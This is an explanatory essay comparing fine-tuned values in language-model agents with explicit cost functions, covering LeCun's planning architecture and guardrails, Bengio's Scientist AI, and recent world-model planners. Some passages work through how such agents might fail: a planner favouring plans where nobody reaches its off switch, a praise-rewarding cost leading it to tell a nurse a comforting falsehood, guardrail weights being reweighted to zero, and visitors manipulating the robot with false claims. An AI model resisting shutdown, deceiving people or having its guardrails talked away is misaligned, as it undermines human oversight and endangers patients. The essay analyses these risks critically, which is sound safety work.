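# Explicit cost functions as an alternative to fine-tuned values in AI agents

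## What does it mean to give an agent explicit objectives instead of fine-tuned values?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as booking flights, editing software or steering a machine through a building. Its developers have to decide what it should try to bring about and what it should leave alone, and then build that decision into the system. Most general-purpose agents now run on large language models. Their developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on examples, preferences or written principles until it behaves roughly as they want. The resulting dispositions are the model's fine-tuned values, which are spread across the billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up the network.

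Some researchers would rather put an agent's values in an explicit objective, separate from the learned parts of the system. The two main proposals come from computer scientists who helped found modern deep learning. Yann LeCun, of New York University and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants agents to plan by predicting where their actions would lead and choosing the ones that score lowest on costs hard-wired by their designers. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the research organisation LawZero, wants to build a predictor with no goals and use its forecasts to veto harmful actions.

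A hospital delivery robot that carries medicine from the pharmacy to the wards should be quick, because patients are waiting. It should not endanger anyone, for example by bumping into a patient on crutches or parking across a fire door. It also should not deceive people, so it should not falsely reassure a nurse that the insulin has left the pharmacy, even if doing so might spare it an interruption. Speed is easy to measure, danger is harder, and deception is hardest because it depends on what the nurse comes to believe. A designer has to build all three requirements into the robot, whether as explicit objectives or as fine-tuned values.

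### How a language model gets its dispositions

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights so that it can predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a vast amount of text. This gives the model command of language and a good deal of knowledge about the world, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025). It also lets the model write in almost anyone's voice. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant.

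That later training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and adjust the weights so that the model is more likely to produce those responses. If a language model ran the hospital robot, the examples might show the robot waiting for a stretcher to pass or admitting to a nurse that the insulin is late.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next in the classic recipe. Reinforcement learning in general means that a system tries things, receives a number (the reward) for how well each one turned out, and changes so as to earn more of it. Nobody can write a formula for the reward of a good conversation, so people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then trains against the reward model's scores, with a penalty for straying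 too far from where it started. A newer method, direct preference optimization, does without the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and in the words of *WildTrace* (2026) it "explicitly encodes the human's preference in models' parameters". (That is already a strange use of "explicitly", since nobody can read the preference there.)

An AI system can also do the judging. In Anthropic's account, quoted by Simon Willison (2024), its model Claude ranked its own answers by how well they fitted a set of character traits, and a preference model was then trained on the rankings. Anthropic now bases much of this training on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document of about eighty pages on the values it hopes Claude will have. The company uses the text directly in training, to generate synthetic data and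 to rank responses, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

After fine-tuning, no single part of the network specifies what the model values, so researchers have to ask it questions and examine the answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this at intervals during training. They asked small open models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. After one Llama model with about three billion weights was fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of the training run. When the same starting model was fine-tuned on a synthetic set of everyday tasks, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while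 that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

Probably no one intended either result. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the chatbot in those conversations, which tended to give guarded answers. They tested models of at most eight billion weights, so the shifts may not be the same size in the far larger systems that companies sell. Fine-tuned values are still hard to measure in those larger systems, because observers have to infer them from behaviour, and the inference covers only the questions somebody thought to ask.

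Anyone can read Anthropic's constitution, but Nathan Lambert, in lecture slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback, calls it a training input rather than a statement of final behaviour. Askell and colleagues agree, and describe Anthropic's training methods as "imperfect and imprecise". A model can even absorb such a text closely enough to recite it, but reciting a document is a different ability from acting on it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in the instructions supplied with the conversation, and how Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training.

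They still prefer trained judgment to a rulebook. Clear rules, they write, are transparent and predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they often fail to anticipate a situation and can do harm when an agent follows them rigidly, whereas trained judgment can adapt. Any explicit objective has to answer the same objection. They keep a short list of absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would do too much harm, and Anthropic trains Claude on those as well.

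### An agent that plans

LeCun's alternative to fine-tuned values comes from control engineering. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, such as where the robot is, who is in the corridor, and what is on the tray. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A *cost* is a number for how bad a state is, equivalent to a reward with the sign reversed. A *planner* searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted states have the lowest total cost. The robot carries out the first step or two of that sequence, observes its surroundings again, and makes a new plan. Engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s, as LeCun (2022) notes in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His own contribution is an architecture in which the world model is learned from observation and part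 of the cost is permanently fixed.

The two approaches differ when the hospital robot reaches a crowded corridor. A language model produces its next action from dispositions it acquired in training. A planning robot predicts that the corridor leads to a near-collision, assigns that outcome a high cost, and compares it with taking the service lift, which is slower but safer. It can make this comparison even if it has never seen an example of a robot taking the lift for that reason. If the hospital decides the robot still passes too close to people, an engineer can raise that one cost without changing the rest of the system.

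LeCun lists four ways to specify how an agent behaves. Its designers can program the behaviour directly, define an objective that produces the behaviour when the agent minimises it, train the agent to copy an expert, or have it infer from watching experts what objective they seem to be pursuing. He argues that an objective is simpler to engineer than a programmed behaviour and more robust, because an agent with an objective can find another way to meet it when conditions change. This is a good argument against programming every behaviour by hand, but it applies much less to trained behaviour, which is the main alternative to explicit objectives and also adapts to some extent.

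In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". His design combines a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, with immutable guardrail objectives that ensure safety. The slides also list learning cost modules among the problems still to solve, so even on LeCun's account some of the costs might have to be learned from data.

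Planning is slow, so an agent can use two more learned parts to reduce the work. The first is a kind of *policy*, which is anything that maps a state directly to an action without search. A language model is a policy that maps text to probabilities for the next word. A planning agent can train an *amortized policy*, a network that learns to output the action that planning would have found. It can also train a *critic*, which estimates the costs that will follow from a state, so that the planner need not look all the way to the end. The amortized policy, the critic, and the world model all learn from data, so they can go wrong *out of distribution*, that is, on inputs unlike their training data. A robot that learned on weekday corridors may predict badly during an evacuation, and even a sensible collision cost will then be evaluated on the wrong predicted future.

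Planning agents also raise the older worry of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to seek resources, survival and control. Suppose the robot's only cost is delivery time. A robot that is switched off delivers nothing, so a capable enough planner would give better scores to plans in which nobody reaches the off switch, even though the cost doesn't include self-preservation. It might also hold a lift that others need. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others for the view that such subgoals arise almost universally from goal-directed optimisation.

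LeCun rejects the conclusion. In his Harvard slides, he calls the idea of robot takeover a mistaken projection of human nature onto machines, and says that intelligence does not go with a desire to dominate even in humans. This seems to miss the argument, which requires only a goal and enough skill at planning, not a desire to dominate. His better reply is that people will design the goals and the guardrails. That is true of his architecture, but safety then depends on what they write. A commenter on LessWrong, in a discussion headed *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, observed that the proposed agent is "an optimizer by design" and that many naive costs, such as one on human pain, would lead a sufficiently advanced version to catastrophe. For example, an agent could reduce pain by sedating every patient in a hospital ward.

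### Taking the goals out

Bengio shares LeCun's distrust of fine-tuning but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to learned implicit agency, their term for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They think it arises in two ways: a model that learns to imitate human writing plausibly also picks up human drives, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards its outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. On this view, if goals are what make a capable system dangerous, giving it a better goal would not remove the danger.

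Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a Predictor, the core of Scientist AI, that only estimates the probability that a statement is true given the data. Its training would never favour one candidate Predictor over another because of its answers' effects on the world. For the hospital robot, it would estimate the probability that someone gets hurt if the robot takes the east corridor now. Ordinary program code around the Predictor, which people can inspect, would compare that risk with the risk of holding back and block the action if the difference passed a threshold. Something else would have to propose the routes. Their formal argument covers only the Predictor, not the safety of complete agents built in this way.

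### Three things that "explicit" can mean

Both proposals are meant to offer something more explicit than fine-tuned values, but "explicit" can refer to three properties, and an objective can have some of them without the others. People may have *written* the objective in words, code or mathematics, so that others can read and dispute it. The objective may be *frozen*, so that nothing changes it after the system is built. And it may be *separate*, a distinct component that the rest of the system uses and that engineers can test or replace without retraining everything else.

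Anthropic's constitution is written but not frozen, since Askell and colleagues expect to revise it, and its influence on a finished Claude model isn't separate from the model's other weights. A reward model is a separate network that engineers can query and test, but no person wrote what it contains. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model. Bhatia and colleagues explain that it computes the reward by comparing the language model's own probabilities with those of a reference copy, so the network being trained also serves as the scorer. Any model is frozen once its owner stops updating the weights, regardless of its values.

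LeCun's intrinsic cost, the fixed part of his cost module, comes nearest to having all three properties. Designers write it, and it sits in its own module. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may change it, because the agent's behaviour could otherwise collapse or drift. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples of what the intrinsic cost would penalise. However, another module, the configurator, can change the relative importance of the fixed cost terms to suit the task. The critic, the other part of the cost module, is also separate, but it is neither written by designers nor fixed. In Scientist AI, people write the blocking rule and its threshold and keep them apart from the Predictor, but a trained network produces the estimate of harm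 that decides each case.

Each property has a different benefit, though none of them makes the objective correct. Because the objective is written down, a hospital's safety officer can read it before the robot moves. Freezing the objective prevents drift but also preserves mistakes. If the designers forgot about fire doors, the robot will keep blocking them until someone builds a new version. Keeping the cost separate lets an engineer test it on a thousand imagined corridors and check the scores.

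Writing down a cost term does not always mean specifying what it penalises. A collision cost can be a short formula over the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and a reader of the formula knows what it penalises, provided that the robot estimates the distance accurately. Designers can also add a deception cost, freeze it and give it its own module. But if the number comes from a network trained on examples that people labelled as deceptive, then the designers wrote only the term's name, and the machine learned from data what counts as deceiving the nurse.

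## How does LeCun's architecture choose actions, and where do its guardrails sit?

In June 2022, LeCun posted version 0.9.2 of *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper about a machine that did not yet exist, on the open reviewing site OpenReview. He writes that almost all of the paper's ideas had appeared elsewhere and that he wanted to assemble them into a consistent whole. In ZDNET's interview *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he called it a working document and said he was waiting for comments. He has since left Meta, and his company AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to build systems that predict what will happen next and choose their actions accordingly, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

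### Six modules

The perception module estimates the current state from cameras and other sensors. It extracts only what the task requires, since most of what a hospital robot could detect in a corridor is irrelevant to its delivery. The world model fills in what the sensors missed, such as a trolley behind a half-open door, and predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions. It works with an abstract summary of the scene rather than predicting every pixel, so it might represent where a patient is heading but leave out the pattern on her dressing gown.

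The actor proposes sequences of actions and eventually sends one to the motors. The cost module reduces any state, observed or imagined, to a single number, which LeCun calls the energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. A short-term memory records states and their costs. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, for example by setting perception to look for door numbers and by weighting each cost term. LeCun admits that the configurator is the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. It is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals, but he leaves open how it would learn to do that.

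All six modules have to be differentiable, which means engineers can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. When the modules are chained together, the same calculation shows how turning a little earlier or driving a little slower would change the predicted cost at the end of the corridor. The actor can use that information to improve a plan without trying every variation.

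### One decision, step by step

LeCun gives the agent two ways of acting, which he compares to Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. In Mode-1, a policy maps the estimated state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. In Mode-2, the agent plans its actions in seven steps.

1. The perception module estimates the current state, s[0], and the cost module computes and stores the cost of that state.
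2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T], such as driving straight down the east corridor.
3. The world model predicts the resulting states one after another, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total, going back through the proposal, the simulation and the scoring as often as necessary.
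6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The whole process then starts again from a new observation.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which can later serve to train the critic.

Most of the difficulty is in the fifth step. If the cost changes smoothly as the actions change, the actor can use the gradient to adjust the whole plan gradually towards lower cost. A choice between the corridor and the service lift has no gradient, because there is no route halfway between them. LeCun would then use other search methods, such as dynamic programming or a tree search that prunes unpromising branches. He concedes that the optimisation may be very difficult in practice.

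The sixth step partly protects the robot from its own bad predictions. The robot carries out only a few seconds of the plan before planning again. If a patient steps out of a doorway, she will appear in the next estimate of the state, and the next plan can take her into account, though this only helps if the robot still has time to stop.

Scoring imagined states also sets the design apart from most reinforcement learning, where the environment supplies the reward and the agent discovers it by acting. LeCun points out that a self-driving system trained this way may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a turn too fast ends badly, whereas a person who understands a little physics expects the skid. His agent has a built-in cost function that it can apply to events that have not happened. In principle, the hospital robot could assign a high cost to a collision without ever having had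 one.

### What goes into the cost

LeCun writes the cost of a state s as the sum of an intrinsic cost, IC, and a trainable cost, TC, which is the critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each ICᵢ is a fixed function that scores one kind of current discomfort. Each TCⱼ is a trained function that either estimates future intrinsic cost or measures progress towards a subgoal. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so it can make the same robot concentrate on its battery at one moment and on a delivery the next.

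Some of the fixed terms LeCun proposes are rough equivalents of pain and hunger. A robot's energy would rise with excessive force on its body, dangerous heat, chemicals or voltage, and a low battery. It would also be high near a fire or while the robot was wielding a dangerous tool. Other terms would help the robot learn and get along with people. Its energy would fall when it met a new situation, which amounts to curiosity, and when its actions had an observable effect. It would also fall when the robot had company, received praise or perceived joy in people nearby, and rise when it perceived their pain. LeCun compares sensing others' joy and pain this way with empathy in social animals.

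A designer can specify some of these terms much more completely than others. A meter measures the battery's charge, but joy in a nearby person is whatever the perception module has learned to classify as joy. The praise term would need care even if the robot recognised praise perfectly. If praise lowers the robot's cost, a plan to tell the nurse what she hopes to hear about the insulin may score better than a plan to tell her the truth.

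LeCun makes the intrinsic cost, which measures the agent's discomfort, immutable to keep the agent's behaviour from collapsing or drifting. An agent that could retrain this measure could lower its discomfort by altering the measure instead of dealing with the source of the discomfort.

However, although the functions ICᵢ are "immutable", their weights uᵢ can change, and a cost term with a weight of zero has no effect on any plan. LeCun recommends that the configurator only reweight the intrinsic terms, because more complex adjustments might make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". Reweighting is simpler to inspect, but it can still switch off a guardrail unless the designers set a minimum weight, which the equations don't include.

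### Guardrails along the whole route

LeCun's slides for a July 2023 talk at MIT already included the separate task objective and immutable guardrail objectives that he later presented in his Harvard lecture. In both talks, the guardrail costs apply to the entire predicted trajectory.

The guardrails cover the whole trajectory, which matters because a robot can act dangerously on the way to a good final state. For example, a robot delivering insulin might brush past a patient on crutches and then reach the ward with nobody near it. A cost on the final state alone would not penalize the near pass. The 2022 formula already added up the costs of all the predicted states, so this is not entirely new. The talks add a separation between the task, which can change from one delivery to the next, and the guardrails, which stay the same.

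In the earlier equations, the guardrails probably belong among the fixed terms of the intrinsic cost, and the task among the trainable terms. LeCun doesn't say this explicitly, but in the MIT slides the intrinsic cost is still immutable and hard-wired, while the trainable cost is configurable and implements subgoals. If so, calling the guardrails immutable might mean that their weights are fixed too. That would close the gap left by the configurator, but it would also prevent the hospital from relaxing a guardrail in an emergency.

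The guardrails work inside the search. As the actor improves a plan, the guardrail costs steer it away from the patient while the task cost steers it towards the ward, so the robot may find a wider path that it wouldn't otherwise have considered. Scientist AI's guardrail instead checks an action that something else has proposed, and can only allow or block it. The drawback of LeCun's design is that safety and speed are combined into one total, and a planner minimising that total will trade one against the other.

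Long tasks need more than one level of planning. In LeCun's example, a trip from his office at New York University to Paris, a high-level planner works in large steps, such as getting to the airport and catching a plane. Each predicted step becomes a subtask for a lower-level planner, which works out details such as how to reach the street and find a taxi. The slides put guardrails at every level of this hierarchy. For the hospital robot, the upper level might choose between floors and the lower level might steer around beds. A guardrail at the upper level alone would do little to keep the robot at a distance from patients, because a prediction as coarse as "the robot is now on the third floor" does not include where anyone is standing.

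### Two routes past a patient

Suppose the robot can take either of two routes to the ward. Route A takes 40 seconds and passes too close to a patient. Route B takes 70 seconds and is clear. The task cost is the time in seconds divided by ten, and the guardrail term is 1 for a near pass and 0 otherwise. The planner multiplies the guardrail term by a weight, w, and adds it to the task cost:

cost of A = 4 + w × 1

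cost of B = 7 + w × 0

With a weight of 2, route A has a cost of 6 and route B has a cost of 7, so the robot takes A and passes too close to the patient. With a weight of 5, route A has a cost of 9, so the robot takes B. The robot's behaviour changes only because somebody chose a different weight, and the world model, the routes and the definition of a near pass are the same in both cases.

The choice changes at a weight of 3, the difference between the two task costs. For each point of weight, the robot will take up to ten extra seconds to avoid one near pass, so at a weight of 5 it will take up to 50. If building work lengthens the clear route to 100 seconds, that route's cost rises to 10, and the robot goes back to passing close to the patient. To prevent near passes entirely, a designer would have to rule out such plans or set the weight higher than the cost of any delay the robot could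 meet.

A term that is either 0 or 1 is also flat almost everywhere, so it gives the actor no slope to follow away from the patient. The robot can still compare two complete routes, as it does here. To improve a single route gradually, it would need a smoother term that rises as the distance shrinks, and the designers would then have to decide how much worse it is to pass at 60 centimetres than at 80.

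The robot may be unable to tell from its sensors whether the patient will turn into her room or keep walking, so the world model can't always make the exact predictions we have assumed so far. LeCun uses latent variables to represent whatever the agent cannot work out from its observations. Each setting of these variables gives a different predicted future, and the number of futures grows very quickly with the number of steps. If three things could happen at each step, ten steps give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible trajectories, so the planner has to sample some of them and discard others.

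It also needs a rule for combining the scores. The 2022 paper suggests minimising the average cost, or a combination of the average and the variance, which measures how widely the possible costs are spread. The MIT slides say that the planner can use either the average case or the worst case. These rules can lead to different choices between the same two routes. Suppose that the weight is still 5 and route B still takes 70 seconds, but route A has only a 30 per cent chance of a near pass. Route A's cost is then 4 if the patient turns away and 9 if she doesn't, which averages 5.5. A robot that plans for the average takes A, because 5.5 is lower than B's 7, but one that plans for the worst case takes B, because 7 is lower than 9.

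Adding the variance to the average cost falls somewhere in between. The variance of A's cost is 5.25, while B's cost is certain, so its variance is zero. If the planner adds a fifth of the variance, A scores 6.55 and the planner still chooses it. If it adds the whole variance, A scores 10.75 and the planner chooses B. The designers therefore also have to choose a weight for the variance, which matters about as much as the weight on the guardrail.

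Worst-case planning is useful for safety only if the world model draws a sensible line between plausible futures and far-fetched ones. LeCun uses something like it for games, where the planner searches for the unknowns that would lead to the worst outcome, as if an opponent were picking them. In a hospital, a person could conceivably step out of any doorway on any route. If the planner considered every conceivable future, all the routes would include a near pass and the guardrail would no longer distinguish between them. The robot would then choose by speed alone and take A.

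### Submission, empathy and kitchen knives

LeCun discussed guardrails again in August 2025, in response to Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had argued that people should build something like maternal instincts into AI, because a baby controlling its mother is the only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. On LinkedIn, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal. He would build the limits into the architecture, so that AI systems could act only to complete "objectives we give them" and only within their guardrails, as quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*.

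LeCun named two main guardrails, "submission to humans" and "empathy", according to Crest Africa. He also wanted many simple, low-level guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives his examples: the system should not run people over, and it should not swing its arm around near people, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife.

The knife rule fits the architecture well. A robot can estimate where its arm will be, how fast it will move and whether anyone is within reach, and a short formula can turn those estimates into a cost. Submission is much harder to write as a function of a predicted state. If the nurse tells the robot to hurry and the patient tells it to stay put, the designers must decide whose instruction counts before they can score either plan. The 2022 paper does include a precursor to empathy in its terms for other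 people's joy and pain. But a robot could lower its predicted cost by avoiding the sight of people in pain, which most of us wouldn't call empathy.

Hinton and LeCun differ on submission, although newspapers and websites reported that they agreed. Submission is the first guardrail on LeCun's list. According to The Decoder, Hinton turned to maternal instincts because he doesn't think people can keep machines permanently subservient. Both think caring should be part of how the machine works rather than depend on what it picks up later.

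LeCun compares the guardrails to the instincts and drives that evolution hardwired into animals. He adds that, as a side effect of parental instincts, humans and many other species also protect and look after helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. He evidently finds this encouraging. The example shows that a hardwired drive can reach well beyond the cases that shaped it, but it isn't evidence that the side effects will usually be so pleasant. A designer would want to know about them beforehand.

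### The case for safety by design

LeCun's case for explicit objectives starts from his view that language models are not controllable and cannot be made reliably factual or non-toxic without a major redesign. He bases this on the fact that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the MIT slides, he assumes that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer n tokens long is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time.

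The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the chance of error is the same at every token, whatever came before, and that an answer never recovers from a mistake. A language model can correct a wrong step in the next sentence. LeCun has sounded less absolute recently. In Seoul in October 2026, he told reporters that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

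A better argument for LeCun's design is that users cannot talk an agent out of its objective if it acts only by minimising that objective. In a language model, the user's message and the trained dispositions feed into the same computation, so a sufficiently odd message may draw out words that the developers trained the model to avoid. In a planning agent, the guardrail cost takes a predicted state as its input. Suppose a visitor tells the hospital robot that they are playing a game in which patients don't count. The planner still has to score every route before the robot moves, and the distance formula still adds the same penalty for a pass at the same distance, whatever the visitor says.

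The protection would also extend to requests that nobody anticipated. Developers who fine-tune a model against manipulation have to hope that their examples cover the next trick. A guardrail cost depends on the plan's predicted outcome, so it doesn't matter whether the visitor used a game, a threat or a forged order from the head of the hospital. This advantage would remain even if language models became much harder to manipulate.

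The argument holds only if the rest of the architecture prevents the prompt from affecting the cost. The configurator takes input from all the other modules, including perception, so a message might cause it to lower a guardrail's weight without changing the guardrail itself. A message can also mislead the robot. If the visitor says that the east corridor is empty and the robot accepts this, the distance formula will correctly assign a low cost to the wrong situation. The argument also doesn't cover Mode-1, where the policy chooses actions without using the cost.

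LeCun has also applied the design to conversation. In his sketch of a dialogue system, the planner searches for an abstract representation of a good answer by minimising a task cost and guardrail costs for things like factuality, toxicity and style. An ordinary language model then turns the representation into words. LeCun states in his slides that such a system does not need fine-tuning from human feedback and that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". But the planner scores only the representation, so whether the resulting sentences are still truthful and polite depends on the language model, the kind of component LeCun had just called uncontrollable.

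The word "guarantees" is too strong for the planning robot as well. Minimisation can at best guarantee that no other plan has a lower total, given the predictions and the weights. With a weight of 2, the hospital robot found the exact minimum and still passed too close to the patient. To guarantee that it keeps its distance, the designers would need reliable predictions and a guardrail that the task cannot outweigh. LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

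LeCun doesn't expect designers to get everything right at the first attempt. In his MIT slides, he proposes aligning AI with human intentions through trial and error and testing in sandboxes, which are closed environments where a failure does no harm. He adds that people already know how to design objectives for "human and superhuman entities", a practice he calls law making. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he describes objective-driven systems with built-in guardrails as safe by construction, and compares the task to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation.

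Both comparisons are reasonable, but much of the quality of laws and aircraft comes from what people learned after putting them to use. Parliaments amend statutes, courts interpret them in cases the drafters didn't foresee, and manufacturers use crash investigations to improve new designs and repair aircraft already in service. An intrinsic cost that can't be modified from outside leaves much less room for this, so its designers would have to do most of their learning in the sandbox, before the robot works with real patients.

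## What has been built, and what do its cost functions contain?

LeCun and his collaborators have built planners that follow part of his design. Two of them, V-JEPA 2-AC from 2025 and LeWorldModel from 2026, choose actions by searching over the predictions of a learned world model. In both, the cost has only one term, the distance from the goal. Some working robots do use explicit safety costs, but these come from a different line of research, on safe control.

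### A robot arm that plans from photographs

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict a *representation* of what was missing (a list of numbers that summarises what is in the picture) rather than the pixels. LeCun proposed this approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in his 2022 paper.

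A network trained only on videos can't predict what will happen if a robot moves its arm. The researchers therefore froze the first network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm operated by people using remote control. The recordings included the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand, but no information about what the operators were trying to do or whether they had succeeded. The resulting world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the current picture and a proposed movement, and predicts the representation of the next picture.

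To give the arm a task, a person supplies a photograph of the finished job. The planner then minimises

E(a) = ‖P(a) − z_g‖₁

where P(a) is the predicted representation after the actions a, and z_g is the representation of the goal photograph. The bars with the small 1 mean that the planner takes the difference between each pair of numbers, ignores the sign, and adds up the results. Each representation contains 16 × 16 × 1,408, or 360,448, numbers.

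The planner searches using the *cross-entropy method*. It samples random movements, scores them all, keeps the best, samples new movements close to those, and repeats. The planner took 16 seconds to choose one movement, using ten rounds of 800 samples each. The arm then carried out that movement, and the planner made a new plan from a new observation.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that learns to copy demonstrations, after fine-tuning Octo on the same collection of robot recordings. The table gives the average success rates across both laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

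| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This is decent evidence that a robot can plan with a learned world model and a written cost, and that it can sometimes do better than a robot that copies people. But twenty trials per task is not many. The arm did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, although the first task includes the second. That could be chance, or it could be because the researchers gave the arm extra help with pick-and-place. They supplied two intermediate photographs, and the program moved on to the next one after a fixed number of steps. So people had already divided the task into subgoals, which LeCun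 wants the configurator to do. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well.

The cost depends only on the final picture, whereas LeCun's guardrails would apply to the whole trajectory. If the hospital robot used this system to put a medicine cup on a tray, sweeping its arm across the nurse's hand on the way would not increase the cost. The distance also covers the whole picture, so if the nurse's sleeve is in view and wasn't in the goal photograph, it counts as a difference, just as a misplaced cup would.

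The planner's one firm limit is that it considers only movements of up to about 13 centimetres. The researchers imposed it because larger movements were out of distribution for the world model, not as a safety rule. Still, it shows how easy some hard constraints are to add. Because the planner never samples a longer movement, no gain on the task can outweigh the limit.

This cost does quite well on the three tests of explicitness: people wrote the formula, nothing changes it during planning, and engineers could replace it without retraining the world model. However, the formula measures distance between learned representations, so training determines which pictures count as close. The predictions are learned too. In one reaching test, the movement with the lowest cost went in the right direction but only about half as far as the correct one. The arm could make up the difference on its next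 move.

### A smaller planner in simulation

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) simplified the training of JEPA models. Earlier ones were prone to *collapse*, in which a network gives every picture nearly the same representation, so its predictions are almost perfect but useless. LeWorldModel prevents this with a two-term training objective. One term penalises wrong predictions and the other keeps the representations spread out. The model has about 15 million weights and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

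That training objective shapes the world model but does not choose any actions. For planning, the researchers use a separate cost:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

Here ẑ_H is the predicted representation at the end of the plan, and z_g is again the representation of the goal picture. The cost is the squared distance between them, so it too does not depend on the states along the way.

The main test was Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96 per cent of trials, compared with 92 per cent for DINO-WM, an earlier planner that uses a pretrained image network, and 78 per cent for PLDM, which, like LeWorldModel, learns everything from pixels. The goals were fairly close, since each was a state that a recorded run had reached 25 time steps after the starting state. LeWorldModel did worse than both other methods on the simplest task,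 moving a dot from one room to another. The researchers suspect that the training term that spreads out the representations is poorly suited to an environment with so little variety.

LeWorldModel finishes planning in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. But it carries out all 25 time steps of a plan before taking a new observation, while V-JEPA 2-AC takes one after every movement. In a hospital corridor, a patient would be more likely to step out of a doorway unnoticed during that longer gap.

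LeCun's design uses gradients to improve a plan where it can, but both of these planners search by sampling. When Maes and colleagues replaced the sampling with plain gradient descent and kept the world model and cost function the same, success on Push-T fell from 96 to 26 per cent. Adam, a more sophisticated gradient method, reached 84 per cent. So an engineer can't tell how the agent will behave from the cost function alone, without also knowing how well the planner searches.

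The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to recover physical facts from the representations. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the recovered position of the cube had a correlation of 0.997 or better with its true position, but the best correlation for its orientation was only 0.22. A guardrail cost that uses this representation can penalise only what the representation contains. It would have good information for a rule against putting the cube in the wrong place, but might have very little for a rule against tipping it over.

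The researchers also measured *surprise*, the gap between what the model predicted and what happened. Surprise rose sharply when they made objects jump to random places. A planner could use high surprise as a warning that its world model had become unreliable, but LeWorldModel's planning cost doesn't include it.

### The missing guardrails

Neither V-JEPA 2-AC nor LeWorldModel has a guardrail cost, for physical safety or anything else, so both lack the "submission" and "empathy" guardrails that LeCun named in 2025. They also lack the fixed drives he described in 2022, such as a penalty for other people's pain. These omissions are understandable, since the researchers were testing whether this kind of planning works at all, but the two systems' success rates are therefore not evidence of whether guardrails work.

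LeCun often presents prediction as a matter of safety. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. He has a point, but his own design also requires a cost function to score the predicted outcomes. If the world model predicts that a robot arm will hit a nurse and the cost function doesn't count the collision, the prediction won't lead the planner to choose another movement.

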